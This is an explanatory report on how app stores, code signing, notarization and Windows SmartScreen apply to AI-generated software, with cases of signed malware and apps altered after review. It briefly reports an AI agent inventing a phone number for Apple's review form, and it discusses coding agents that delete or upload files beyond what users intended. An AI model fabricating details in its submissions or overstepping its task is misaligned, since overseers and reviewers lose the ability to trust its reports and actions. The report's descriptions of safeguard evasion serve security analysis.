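# Platform gatekeepers as a control point for AI-generated software

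## What platform gatekeepers check, and how AI-generated software reaches a device

A platform gatekeeper is a company that controls a route by which software reaches a device. Apple decides which apps an iPhone will run, Google runs the Google Play store and sets security rules for certified Android phones, and Microsoft maintains the warnings and trust rules that Windows applies to downloaded programs. (The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, uses "gatekeeper" in a narrower legal sense, and Apple calls a Mac security feature Gatekeeper.) Platform gatekeepers developed their checks around programs that people spent weeks or months writing and then released in finished form.

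Dekker and Hogben (2011) made an early case for this kind of control in *Appstore security*, a paper for the EU's cybersecurity agency. They noted that phones suffered far fewer malware attacks than PCs. They thought security design had helped, though the PC's larger market share also played a part. The supply of software has changed since then, because AI models now write whole applications from a request in plain language, a practice called vibe coding. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, cite a figure of more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026 from Lovable, a company that sells such a service.

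### The controls, in the order a program meets them

Gatekeepers check a developer's identity before they check any code. Apple verifies the real-world identity of a person or business before it issues the certificate that iPhone software needs, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. Google has a similar rule, developer verification, which began to reach apps from other participating stores in four countries in September 2026, according to Google's *Android developer verification*. Verifying who made a program doesn't show what the program does. If the check works, it does so by making repeat offences harder. Dekker and Hogben noted that attackers can steal a developer's login, and that a small developer can drop a name that has gained a bad reputation and start again under another.

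Code signing then ties the program to that identity. The signer creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps one private. A certification authority confirms who the signer is and issues a certificate that links the signer to the public key. The signer then uses the private key to sign the finished code, and any device can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has altered it since. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, lists what can still go wrong, including theft of the private key, misplaced trust in a certificate and a valid signature on malicious code.

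Automated scanning is the first control that examines behaviour. Static analysis reads the code without running it. It can cover every path through a program, but it raises false alarms and works poorly on code that the maker has deliberately scrambled. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a controlled environment and records what happens. It can catch code that an app loads only while running, but it misses whatever the test fails to trigger. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* that popular development frameworks now package an app's logic in forms that older tools cannot easily read.

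Apple's notarization of Mac software distributed outside its store is mostly a scan of this kind, and Apple guarantees little about the result. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, notarization proves that Apple received a copy of the code, checked it for malware and found no known malware. Google runs more than 10,000 checks on each app it publishes on Google Play and keeps rechecking apps after release. It also uses generative AI to help its human reviewers find malicious patterns.

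Human reviewers can catch problems that scanners cannot judge, such as Dekker and Hogben's example of an app that imitates another to fool its users. They can also tell whether an app matches its description or is offensive. But they work from the finished app and a demo login, and don't receive the code on the developer's own servers. Human review is also hard to scale, so Dekker and Hogben suggested reserving it for sensitive functions. The UK government's *Literature review on security and privacy policies in apps and app stores* found that some stores had formal review and malware scanning, while others were permissive enough for threats to pass through unnoticed.

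Once the app is on the device, the sandbox limits what it can reach. On an iPhone, each app has its own directory, cannot read other apps' files or change the system, and can reach anything else only through services the operating system provides, as Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains. Special privileges require entitlements, which are declarations inside the signed app that nobody can change after signing. Permission prompts leave other decisions to users, who, as Dekker and Hogben warned, are often unable to make good ones. The sandbox works even if nobody has understood the program, but it does little to protect data the user has willingly handed over. For example, an app with permission to read bank statements can send them to the wrong place.

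The last step is revocation, in which the gatekeeper withdraws trust from a certificate, a developer or an app. On many phones it can also delete the app remotely. Somebody has to notice the harm first, and remote deletion works only if the app has stayed where the system can remove it. In the 2011 DroidDream attack on Android, malicious code escaped the sandbox, so Google's remote removal could not delete it.

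How much these checks matter depends on whether people can bypass them. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* states that outside the EU, every iPhone app must come from the App Store. Inside the EU, according to Apple's *App security overview*, users can also install apps from alternative marketplaces (app stores that Apple does not run) and from authorised developers' websites, and Apple notarizes those apps against a shorter set of rules. Android has long permitted sideloading (installing an app without a store), and Mac users may run what Apple calls "completely unsigned and untrusted code". Dekker and Hogben warned that easy bypasses make most other defences useless, but that a very tight system tempts people to break its restrictions and lose its protections altogether.

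### Why review needs a fixed program

Review before release assumes that the program a reviewer inspected is the one that later runs. Signing partly ensures this by letting the device confirm that the code has not changed. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) are meant to cover the rest by requiring developers to submit final versions, forbidding hidden or dormant features and, in Guideline 2.5.2, barring an app from downloading or running code that changes what it does.

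The rule is necessary because a signature check doesn't cover the scripts an app receives after installation. Many apps contain an interpreter, a component that reads and carries out scripts, and its signature stays valid whatever script it receives. Wu and colleagues describe commercial tools, such as CodePush and Shorebird, that deliver new code to installed apps without a fresh review. The big stores restrict this practice, but some developers use it anyway. In the dishonest version, a bait-and-switch app shows reviewers one function and offers users another after approval. An app can also change without new code when its server sends different content. If an app contains a generative model, the same input may produce different outputs on different days, so a test session cannot establish what users will get.

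Apple enforces part of the assumption in hardware. An ordinary iPhone app cannot write new machine code into memory and then run it, because the system allows this only for software with an entitlement that Apple reserves for itself. Safari has that entitlement and uses it to run the JavaScript in web pages quickly. The browser therefore routinely produces and runs machine code for programs that Apple has not reviewed.

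### One budget app, four routes

Suppose someone asks an AI model for a household budget app that imports bank statements, sorts the spending into categories and shares the totals with a partner through an online database. The request can lead to much the same program by four routes, and the controls differ greatly between them.

An app submitted to a store faces every control, and AI can now do most of the maker's share of the work. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it. The agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and see the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials, and the development itself used $25 of computing. It also invented a phone number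 for the review form. This single run with a simple app shows that an agent can complete the process, but not how often it would succeed. A budget app must also comply with Apple's rule against apps "indistinguishable from what's already widely available", wording that dates from June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026).

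The user can instead generate the budget app inside an app that the store has already approved. AI app builders turn a plain-language request into a working app, and some display the result within their own window. Apple reviewed the builder but not the budget app, which did not exist at the time. The budget app is still sandboxed, but under the builder's limits, so a builder with access to the camera and contacts may be able to pass that access on. Apple requires embedded mini apps to follow store rules, and a host app may not give them access to the phone's native functions without Apple's permission, according to Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*. MacRumors's *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) reports that Apple cited Guideline 2.5.2 when it blocked updates to some builders in 2026.

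The budget app can also be a web page, which needs no app store's approval. Most AI-built software seems to take this form. Of the 9,041 open-source applications that Deng and colleagues collected, 8,695 were web applications. The true share may be lower, because they looked only for projects made with Claude Code or Lovable, and Lovable specialises in web applications. Apple recommends the web to developers whose ideas do not fit its rules, telling them "there is always the open internet". The browser's sandbox isolates the page from the rest of the device, but gatekeepers provide little other protection.

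Finally, the user can have an AI agent write the program on the computer that will run it. No reviewer sees this on-device generated software before it runs. On a Mac, the agent may write a script and start it within seconds. An iPhone is much less open to this because all executable code needs a signature from an Apple-issued certificate. However, Apple suggests that people who build apps for family and friends install them through Xcode, its programming tool. Google offers students, teachers and hobbyists an account that requires no government-issued ID and can share an app with up to 20 devices.

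| Control | Submitted to a store | Generated inside an approved app | Opened as a web page | Generated and run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | Covers the maker | Covers the builder's company only | None from the gatekeeper | None on a Mac |
| Code signing | Covers the app | Covers the builder only | Covers the browser only | Optional on a Mac, compulsory on an iPhone |
| Automated scanning | Before release, and on Google Play afterwards too | Builder only | No store scan | Device antivirus at most |
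| Human review | Yes | Builder only | None | None |
| Sandbox and permissions | The app's own limits | The builder's limits | The browser's limits | Depends on what access the user gave the agent |
| Revocation | Removes the app | Removes the builder and every app inside it | No installed app to remove | Usually nothing to withdraw |

### Four ways the budget app could do harm

Gatekeepers built their controls mainly to deal with malicious makers, such as one who publishes a budget app that forwards bank statements to a thief. Identity checks make it harder for such a maker to publish, scanners look for familiar attack code, and revocation limits the damage. AI makes it easier to try again after a ban, and it probably weakens scans that rely on recognising malware from earlier attacks.

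A careless maker is harder for these controls to deal with. The app does what it promises, its author is honest and identifiable, and its database lets strangers read every household's accounts. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) traces such flaws to what code generation rewards, which is code that runs and satisfies the literal request, while users seldom spell out security requirements. (The effect is not uniform; the same survey cites a study of C programming that found a smaller one.)

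Deng and colleagues audited 200 applications that were live on the public internet. Four automated audits of each application produced 11,150 reports in total. The researchers removed duplicates, sent harmless test probes to the live sites and reviewed the remaining reports by hand, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities. At least one vulnerability was present in 91% of the applications, and about two thirds of the vulnerabilities were rated critical or high in severity. One application, a healthcare platform, exposed a large volume of customer information. Better prompts and security-hardened tools reduced the vulnerabilities but did not eliminate them.

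App review would probably have missed these flaws, even though Apple requires "appropriate security measures" for user data. A reviewer who logs in to the budget app with one demo account sees one household's figures, correctly displayed. The flaw is on the server, in the rule that sets which database rows each user may read. An official vulnerability record from 2025 describes the same failure in sites that Lovable had generated, where attackers could read user data without logging in.

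The route also affects how much a flaw matters. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested everyday automation scripts of the kind a non-expert would request and found vulnerabilities in every one, across three AI platforms and three types of task. But a vulnerable script that only its owner runs, on the owner's files, gives an attacker far less to work with than an open database on the internet, so this result is not necessarily worse than the figure for web applications.

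The third danger is harmful content. A chatbot inside the budget app might abuse a user who overspends, or produce sexual material for a child who borrows the phone. Malware scanning doesn't address this, so Apple relies on content rules. For user-generated content, it also requires filters and a way to report problems and block abusive users. Most of these rules apply only in the App Store. Apple marks only one clause of its general ban on objectionable content, the one on false information and fake features, as also applying to notarized iPhone apps in the EU.

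Generated code can also do things its user didn't want. An agent asked to tidy a folder of bank statements might delete the originals or upload them to an outside service for conversion. Nobody intended harm, and there is no outside developer to identify or ban. *LACUNA* (2026) treats this as model error, because even an honest model writes code unreliably and may produce code that accesses something it should not. The paper proposes having a compiler check each piece of generated code against fixed limits before it runs.

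*SecReason* (2026) targets insecure code even earlier, by inspecting the model's draft while the model is still reasoning and inserting warnings. This matters because coding agents often run their own output with no human inspection, and on one benchmark between 13.2% and 35.6% of the working programs failed a security test. Both checks belong in the tool that generates the code. Among the gatekeeper's own controls, only the sandbox and permissions do much to limit an agent that oversteps, but users often have already given it wide access to make it useful.

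### Judging a control

Controls as different as a signature and a human reviewer can be compared by asking four questions. One is how much of the software people actually run is covered by the control. Mandatory signing on the iPhone covers all native code but no web pages. App review covers a budget app in the store but not the same app in a browser, so strict review may just shift software to other channels.

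Detection is the share of harmful programs that the control finds among those it covers. This is hard to measure from outside. A store can count the apps it rejected, but that count doesn't show how many harmful ones it approved. Detection may be good for known malware and close to zero for a badly configured database.

Identity verification may deter a thief who fears prosecution from trying, but it does less against one who can steal or buy someone else's account. People who make harmful software through carelessness have no harmful plan to give up, although the prospect of a ban might prompt them to test a little more.

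Gatekeeping also depends on speed, both in approving software and in stopping it once harm appears. In the experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, 97.5% of the roughly $1,000 cost went on having the agent check whether Apple had finished its review. A software maker who wants to reach the public can tolerate that wait, but someone who generates a budget script, runs it once and deletes it will finish before any review could begin, leaving the gatekeeper nothing to revoke.

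## Code signing and notarization on Windows and the Mac

Anyone can put a Windows or Mac program on a website. Microsoft and Apple cannot inspect all of this software in advance, so they have mostly tried to hold its makers accountable. A maker who signs a program attaches a verified name to it, and that name loses its good standing if the program proves harmful. This works badly if criminals can get names cheaply or lose little when a name is discredited. It also assumes that a program has an established maker and reaches its users as a download, which is often untrue of AI-generated software.

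### A signed download on Windows

Someone who wants to offer the budget app as a Windows download starts by getting a certificate. Many certification authorities sell them. Microsoft also offers a signing service, Artifact Signing, which costs about $10 a month and includes an identity check, according to its guidance for developers. The maker then signs the finished program, usually adding a timestamp from an independent server. The timestamp proves the program was signed while the certificate was valid, so the signature remains valid after the certificate expires.

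When a user downloads the program, the browser attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, which records that the file came from the internet. Opening a file with this label triggers SmartScreen, Microsoft's reputation service. Windows sends Microsoft the file's hash and details of its signature. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Lawrence (2024), who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, lists the possible results in *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep*. Windows runs a file without a prompt if Microsoft knows it is good, and blocks it with a red box if Microsoft knows it is malicious. If Microsoft doesn't recognise the file, or Windows can't reach the service, the user sees a warning and can choose to continue.

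SmartScreen relies on the record of the file and its signer. A new program from a new publisher has no record, so its first users see a warning even if the signature is valid, though the signature adds the publisher's verified name to the warning. Microsoft gives no exact threshold for clearing the warning, but says this can take "several weeks and hundreds of clean installs". Later versions can benefit from the certificate's reputation if the publisher signs them with the same certificate. An unsigned program has to build its record again after every update, because each update has a new hash.

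From about 2013 to 2019, developers could skip the wait by buying an Extended Validation certificate, a more expensive kind with stricter identity checks. SmartScreen gave anything signed with one a good reputation by default. *Microsoft SmartScreen & Extended Validation (EV) Code Signing Certificates* (Haber, 2012) warned developers that a certificate would lose its reputation if they used it to distribute malicious code. Microsoft has since ended the special treatment. The surest way to avoid a warning now is to publish through the Microsoft Store, where Microsoft signs the app.

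### A notarized app on the Mac

On the Mac, Apple both makes the operating system and issues the certificates. A developer joins Apple's developer programme, for which Apple has long charged $99 a year, and receives a Developer ID certificate. The developer signs the app with it and uploads a copy for notarization. If Apple's scan finds no problems, Apple issues a ticket that records the approval. The user's browser marks the download as quarantined, and when the user first opens the app, a Mac feature called Gatekeeper checks the signature and the ticket, and whether Apple has revoked either.

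A Mac app can still run without notarization, but Apple has made this harder. Users could once override the warning by control-clicking the app, but macOS Sequoia removed that shortcut. *Sequoia Removes Gatekeeper Contextual Menu Override* (Tsai, 2024) collects reactions to the change. The writer Jason Snell had to open the security settings, approve the app there, confirm the choice again and enter a password. Snell understood why Apple wanted to make it harder for criminals to talk people through the override, but called the result "ridiculous". Tsai, who sells Mac software, worried that Apple might add human review to Mac notarization and use it to judge apps that aren't in its store. Some of Tsai's customers also encountered a bug that made Gatekeeper reject properly notarized apps as damaged.

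Apple can revoke a Developer ID certificate without going through anyone else. On Windows, Microsoft can treat a signer as malicious in SmartScreen, but only the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, and there are dozens of these authorities.

### How criminals obtained valid signatures

*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) was the first systematic study of signed malware on Windows. It reviewed more than 150,000 malware samples from a 2014 data set and found 325 with signatures, according to Threatpost's *Assessing Weaknesses in Public Key Infrastructure*. Of those signatures, 189 were valid and 136 were malformed, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*. Signed malware made up only about 0.2% of the sample, but a signature was valuable to attackers, partly because antivirus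 programs often skipped signed files.

*Issued for Abuse*, a 2018 study by Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, examined four leading underground vendors of code-signing certificates. The vendors had a reliable supply and seemed to be getting new certificates directly from the certificate authorities, probably by setting up shell companies or impersonating real ones. The researchers explained that malware authors needed such vendors to get signatures that would not identify them, while makers of adware and other unwanted programs were often content to sign under their own names. Outsiders had trouble spotting the abuse because, as *Issued for Abuse* notes, no official list of legitimate software publishers exists.

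*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found that revoking certificates often failed to limit the damage from their abuse. An authority that revokes a certificate has to choose a date from which signatures stop being valid. Malware signed before that date still passes the check, but a date that is too early also invalidates older programs from the honest company whose key was stolen. The study found that authorities chose wrong dates and that some revocations never reached users' computers. On average, 171 days passed between the discovery of abuse and revocation, according to *Code Signing*, a summary of the study from the security company Symantec. Authorities also have to publish each revocation indefinitely, because a timestamped signature has no end date.

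Newer evidence suggests these problems have persisted. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,216,113 signed malicious Windows files, the latest from October 2024. About 1.3 million were malware and the rest were unwanted programs. They set out to collect signed files, so these totals don't show how common signing is among malware. Some 82% of the malware had invalid signatures, so Windows would normally flag it as coming from an unknown developer. The 228,206 pieces of malware signed with certificates from publicly trusted authorities were more worrying, because Windows presented them to users in the same way as legitimate software.

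Unwanted programs made up 88% of the malicious files with trusted certificates. This fits the earlier finding that adware makers don't mind giving their names, so identity checks do little to discourage them.

Certificate authorities had revoked 2,072 of the 11,797 trusted certificates that had signed malware, or 17.56%. In the 2017 study, they had revoked 27 of 111, about 24%. I would not read much into the fall, because the older sample was small and, in the newer data, authorities did better with certificates issued after 2019.

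 Even so, when the researchers wrote, about 91,000 of the malware files still passed Microsoft's own signature-checking tool, including its check for revocation.

The same study found that an average of 51 days passed between the signing of a malicious file and its first detection on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. The average was 66 days for malware signed with a stolen key. Owners often seemed not to notice a theft, since 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software afterwards. Some criminals kept spares by obtaining several certificates under the same name or a slightly altered one. Zhao and colleagues found 315 cases in which criminals used a spare to get malware around a revocation.

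Microsoft's own certificates seemed to be an exception in this data. They turned up in malware much less often than their share of legitimate signing would predict, and the researchers tentatively credited Microsoft with effective prevention. But from at least May 2025, a criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest was selling signatures obtained through Artifact Signing. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group created more than a thousand certificates, very likely using stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the identity check. Its customers included ransomware groups, one of which bought advertisements that led people to a fake Microsoft Teams installer.

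Each Fox Tempest certificate was valid for only 72 hours. This limited how long a criminal could use it to sign new files, but a timestamped signature made in that period can remain valid long after the certificate expires. Microsoft revoked over a thousand certificates and disrupted the service in May 2026, about a year after it began.

Criminals have got malware through Apple's notarization too. *Notarized Atomic Stealer (AMOS)* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Jamf, which sells security software for Apple devices, found at least three password-stealing programs that Apple had notarized under a single developer identity. *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025) describes another notarized app that Jamf found. The app fetched its harmful script from a server after the user opened it, so the copy Apple scanned did not contain the script. Some samples of the app triggered only one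 antivirus engine on VirusTotal. Apple revoked the certificate after Jamf reported it.

In July 2026 Jamf described CrashStealer, malware that posed as Apple's crash reporter and used a legitimate Developer ID (Palmer, 2026, *New MacOS Malware Exploits Legitimate Developer ID*). The Mac specialist site eclecticlight.co warns that fraudulent apps are "commonly notarised". These cases show that malware can pass Apple's notarization scan, but not how often, because nobody outside Apple knows how much malware the scan has turned away.

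### What the checks cost attackers and small developers

A legitimate developer can sign Windows software for about $10 a month, while Fox Tempest charged between $5,000 and $9,500 to sign malware. The difference roughly shows how much identity checks add to the price of signing malware, although it also includes the seller's profit. The price probably deters amateurs, but it is a modest expense for ransomware groups. Microsoft linked Fox Tempest to ransomware affiliates with observed proceeds in the millions.

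Attackers also face more delay than when an Extended Validation certificate guaranteed a good reputation. A certificate obtained with a false identity now starts with no reputation, so SmartScreen may still warn the first victims. A key stolen from an established company is therefore probably worth more, since it comes with the company's track record. Losing a certificate hurts an attacker who has only one, but Fox Tempest could replace each one it lost.

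Some attackers don't sign their malware. *Fake Zoom installer tricks Mac users into bypassing Gatekeeper* (Chawake, 2026) describes malware that came with instructions for getting past Apple's warning and then tricked users into giving up their administrator password. Apple's extra steps make this deception more work, but they don't stop a user who trusts the instructions.

For small developers, the fees matter less than the users they may lose when a warning appears. In a programmers' forum thread titled *Microsoft SmartScreen and OV Certificates*, one developer complained that apps signed with a new certificate still triggered SmartScreen after seven weeks. Another reported that the warnings stopped after seven months. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that "several weeks" can be optimistic for software with a small audience. Microsoft's guidance offers no way to request a reputation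 review for consumers' computers, but Lawrence suggests submitting files signed with a new certificate to Defender in advance, so that Microsoft's systems have a record of the certificate.

Higher certificate fees would probably not reduce abuse much. Zhao and colleagues found no significant relationship between the price of a standard one-year certificate at the ten largest authorities and the number of abused certificates. Ten authorities are a small sample, but the result gives little reason to charge honest developers more.

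### New builds from AI tools start with no history

Reputation takes time and many users to build, and AI-generated programs often have neither. Someone might ask an AI tool to change a budget app every few days, and each unsigned version would start with no reputation. If only two people use the app, it will never reach hundreds of installs. Lawrence notes a similar problem with software that companies write for their own staff, which may never have enough users to earn a good reputation.

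SmartScreen once failed to recognise the installer for Adobe's Acrobat, one of the world's most common programs, because every download had a different hash. Adobe had added different data to the signature area of each copy. Most Windows machines ignore such additions, but a Microsoft employee's computer had a stricter setting and treated the installer as unsigned, so SmartScreen had to rely on the hash. AI tools could routinely create the same situation by giving each user a slightly different program.

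SmartScreen would show much the same warning for a harmless personal tool and for newly built malware. As people generate more of their own software, a larger share of these warnings will probably be about harmless programs, and users may begin to dismiss the warnings habitually.

Signing would let new versions benefit from an existing reputation, but it isn't obvious who should sign. A company that runs an AI app builder could sign every customer's program with its own certificate. The programs would share the company's reputation, but one customer's malware could destroy it for everyone, because Microsoft removes the reputation from a certificate used to sign a malicious app. The company could instead have each customer obtain a certificate, but every customer would then have to pay, pass an identity check and start with no reputation.

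Neither arrangement would catch careless mistakes. A budget app whose online database is open to strangers could still earn an excellent reputation from hundreds of clean installs.

### Programs built on the machine that runs them

SmartScreen normally checks only files with the Mark of the Web. Browsers and some email and messaging programs add that label, but compilers do not. If an AI agent writes and compiles the budget app on the user's own PC, the app will usually run without a SmartScreen check. Antivirus software may still scan it.

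Apple treats locally built Mac apps similarly, judging by its response to a security report in July 2026. Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk showed that malicious code already running on a Mac could replace an app the user had already downloaded and opened, without triggering a new Gatekeeper warning. According to SC Media's *macOS Gatekeeper vulnerability allows app replacement* (2026), Apple closed the report on the grounds that its protections don't cover locally built apps, and that a completely overwritten app counts as one. Fadilpašić's *Experts claim to have found more weaknesses in Apple's Gatekeeper tool* (2026) drew the same conclusion about locally built apps. The researchers replied that Gatekeeper's validation is too lax. Apple's position spares programmers from needing approval for every test build, but it also leaves AI-generated programs unchecked.

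Windows 11 has a stricter option called Smart App Control. Lawrence's *Smart App Control* (2026) explains that it checks all the code that Windows and its script engines load, including the supporting files that SmartScreen ignores. If a file is unsigned, Windows checks it against Microsoft's cloud service and blocks it unless it is known to be trustworthy, wherever it came from. A self-signed certificate doesn't help, because the certificate must trace back to an authority that Microsoft trusts. Smart App Control would therefore block a freshly compiled, unsigned budget app, even on the computer that built it. A script run by a separately installed interpreter, such as Python, might get through, since Windows may check only the interpreter.

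| Program | SmartScreen | Smart App Control, if on | Gatekeeper on the Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned download | Warns; user can continue | Blocks it unless Microsoft knows it to be trustworthy | Blocks it until the user approves it in settings |
| Download signed by a new publisher | Warns and shows the publisher's name | Allows it if the certificate is from a trusted authority | Allows it if Apple has notarized it |
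| Unsigned program built on the same computer | Usually makes no check | Blocks it unless Microsoft knows it to be trustworthy | Usually makes no check |

Many people who generate code won't have this protection. Smart App Control starts in an evaluation mode, in which Windows monitors how the owner uses the computer. Microsoft's *Smart App Control Frequently Asked Questions* says that Windows turns the feature off if it would interrupt legitimate work too often, and gives developers as an example. Windows may treat someone who regularly builds programs with an AI agent like a developer, even though that person lacks a developer's ability to judge the code. Until April 2026, users who turned Smart App Control off could not turn it back on. They can now switch it off for a project and restore it later.

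In February 2026, Microsoft announced in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* that Windows would move towards running only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default. The first version, described in November 2026 in *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection*, requires signed drivers but not signed apps. Microsoft expects to release it generally in 2027. If Microsoft later extends the requirement to apps, people who generate software at home will need either a certificate or an exception, which the February plan would let users grant for individual apps.

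## iPhone App Review and apps that change after approval

Windows and Mac users can usually run a program that nobody has approved if they are willing to get past a warning, but most iPhone users can't. Apple inspects every app and update before it enters the App Store, although the EU and now Japan allow other iPhone app stores, according to Apple's guidelines. Apple's *App Review* lists what the company reviews: apps, updates, bundles of apps, in-app purchases and in-app events. The list doesn't include changes on a developer's own server, although many apps depend on a server for their content and some of their functions.

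An approval therefore covers the code the developer submitted and whatever the server was doing on the day of the review. Apple tries to keep apps close to that approved state by forbidding them to download new features. This rule restricts new code on the phone but does much less to limit changes in how the server behaves.

### Guideline 2.5.2 and its history

Under Guideline 2.5.2, an app must be self-contained. It may not read or write data outside its own area of the phone, and it may not "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality". Apple also applies this rule to apps it notarizes for other stores.

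The original rule was blunter: "Apps that download code in any way or form will be rejected." Hacklines' *Fixing Section 2.5.2* traces how the rule changed. The essay is by the makers of iSH, an app that lets people run Linux programs on an iPhone. The rule has hurt them, but they accept that app review would not work without something like it. In practice, the rule matters for scripts, since the iPhone already blocks new machine code.

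An older version of guideline 2.5.2, which iClarified reproduces, banned downloaded code whether or not it changed a feature. The current version bans downloaded code only if it introduces or changes a feature. This helps developers who want to make small repairs, but somebody now has to decide what counts as a feature.

Apple enforced the rule on a large scale in March 2017, when it warned developers whose apps contained patching tools such as Rollout and JSPatch. JSPatch put a small script engine inside an app. When the app started, it fetched a script from the developer's server that could replace the app's own functions. Developers liked this because they could fix a crash within minutes instead of waiting for Apple to approve an update. But JSPatch could also give an approved app new behaviour, and an attacker who intercepted the script could take over the app. Apple objected to the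 capability itself, so even developers who had used it only for repairs had to remove it.

Apple has always allowed some downloaded scripts, though. Its developer agreement, a contract separate from the guidelines, has long permitted interpreted code that doesn't change an app's main purpose, create a store for other software or bypass the phone's security. This helps explain why some update tools, such as CodePush, survived the 2017 action. Apple largely trusts developers to stay within these limits when they use such tools.

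### Exceptions for web pages, learners and mini apps

The web is the largest exception, since Apple doesn't review the JavaScript in web pages. Guideline 2.5.6 requires apps that browse the web to use WebKit, Apple's browser engine, unless Apple permits another. Many ordinary apps also display web pages within the app, for example to show a help screen or take a payment. Guideline 4.2 requires an app to be more than "a repackaged website", but an app can meet this requirement with a few features of its own and load the rest from a web page.

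Apple added an exception for education in June 2017. Apps that teach programming, or let students test code, may download code "in limited circumstances". They may not use the code for any other purpose, and the user must be able to see and edit all of it. The last condition makes it harder for a developer to hide a new feature in a supposed lesson.

The makers of iSH argue that Apple should consider who supplies the code. A script that a user types into a programming app doesn't change the app, but a developer who sends the app a script may be evading review. They complain that guideline 2.5.2 doesn't make this distinction, so reviewers misapply it. In one review, Apple's reviewer installed code in iSH and then rejected the app for installing code. The makers removed the tool that installs software packages, but the next reviewer downloaded it again and rejected iSH for containing it. The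 makers compare this to rejecting a drawing app because of what somebody could draw in it.

The comparison is fair for a person who writes a script by hand. It is less helpful when the user types a request and the developer's server writes the code, because the user and the developer have then both contributed. Apple used 2.5.2 against AI app builders of this kind in 2026. Apple can apply the rule even to apps that download no code. In *Rejected for Guideline 2.5.2*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the maker of an AI tool describes an app that let users share prompt templates. Each template contained a form, and the app sent the completed prompt to a server, which returned an AI's response. Apple rejected the app because it "allows users to install apps created by other users". The developer suspected that the reviewer had misread the word "install".

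Guideline 4.7 covers software that an app offers but doesn't contain, such as mini apps and games written in web languages, streaming games, chatbots and plug-ins. It also lets emulators of old game consoles and PCs download games. The host app's developer is responsible for all of this software, and Apple can reject the whole app if any of it breaks the rules. The developer must also filter objectionable material, get the user's consent each time the app shares data with a piece of software, and restrict software that exceeds the app's age rating.

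The host must also give Apple an index with links to all the software it offers. Reviewers can use the index to check items after Apple approves the host. This suits a catalogue of 50 mini games, but it suits an AI app builder less well because most of the builder's apps don't exist until a user asks for them.

### Apple's fraud figures

Apple terminated about 193,000 developer accounts in 2025 (Rijo 2026, *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*), up from more than 146,000 in 2024. Apple reported that its reviewers handled more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected more than 1.9 million, or about a quarter.

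App Review very likely stops some dangerous apps, but most of those 1.9 million rejections can't be counted as harmful apps stopped. Apple also rejects apps that crash, have incomplete descriptions or are too similar to existing ones. Developers can fix the problem and resubmit, so one harmless app may be rejected several times and still end up in the store.

The account figures come closer to measuring fraud, but one group can open many accounts. A rise of about a third in a year could mean that fraud grew, that Apple became better at finding it, or that Apple became quicker to punish it. The totals also do not show how many developers lost an account by mistake.

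Apple could estimate how many harmful apps it has let through by thoroughly testing a random sample of approved apps some months after approval, installing some through advertisements as ordinary users do. If Apple published the results, outsiders could judge App Review much better than they can from the total number of rejections. For now, the best public evidence of what App Review misses comes from security companies, journalists and campaigners, who search specifically for bad apps and so can't say how common they are.

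### Malware that passed review

The XcodeGhost malware, discovered in September 2015, got into the App Store through developers who didn't know their apps contained it. Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, was slow to download in China, so some developers there used copies from file-sharing services. Somebody had altered those copies to insert extra code into every app built with them. The developers then signed the apps and submitted them under their real names. The code sent details about the phone to a server and could receive commands, such as one to open a web address.

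One of the infected apps was WeChat, the most widely used messaging service in China. According to internal Apple emails that became public years later in its court case with Epic Games, the total was more than 2,500 apps and 128 million users. Identity checks and signing did not stop the malicious code, because the developers were genuine and signed the apps after the code had been inserted. App Review was the remaining check that could have caught the code before release, but it approved thousands of infected apps.

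In February 2025, the security company Kaspersky reported finding the SparkCat malware in apps on both the App Store and Google Play. The malware asked for access to the user's photos, read any text in them and sent only selected pictures to the attackers. It was looking mainly for screenshots of recovery phrases, the lists of words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet and let anyone who has them empty it. Kaspersky couldn't establish whether the apps' developers had taken part or had unknowingly included somebody else's malicious component.

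A reviewer would have had trouble recognising this as theft. Many apps have a good reason to ask for photos, such as attaching a picture to a customer support message, and reading text in an image is also an ordinary feature. The sandbox didn't prevent the theft because users had given permission. In June 2025 Kaspersky described a related program, SparkKitty, which also reached both stores. It took photos less selectively, so victims could lose private pictures as well as money.

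The XcodeGhost and SparkCat malware was already in the apps when Apple approved them. Better scanning might have found it, and once researchers had identified the code, Apple could search for it in other apps. If a harmful function was never in the submitted app, scanning can't find it there, and Apple can't search for it in other submitted apps the same way.

### Undressing apps that a reviewer could have tested

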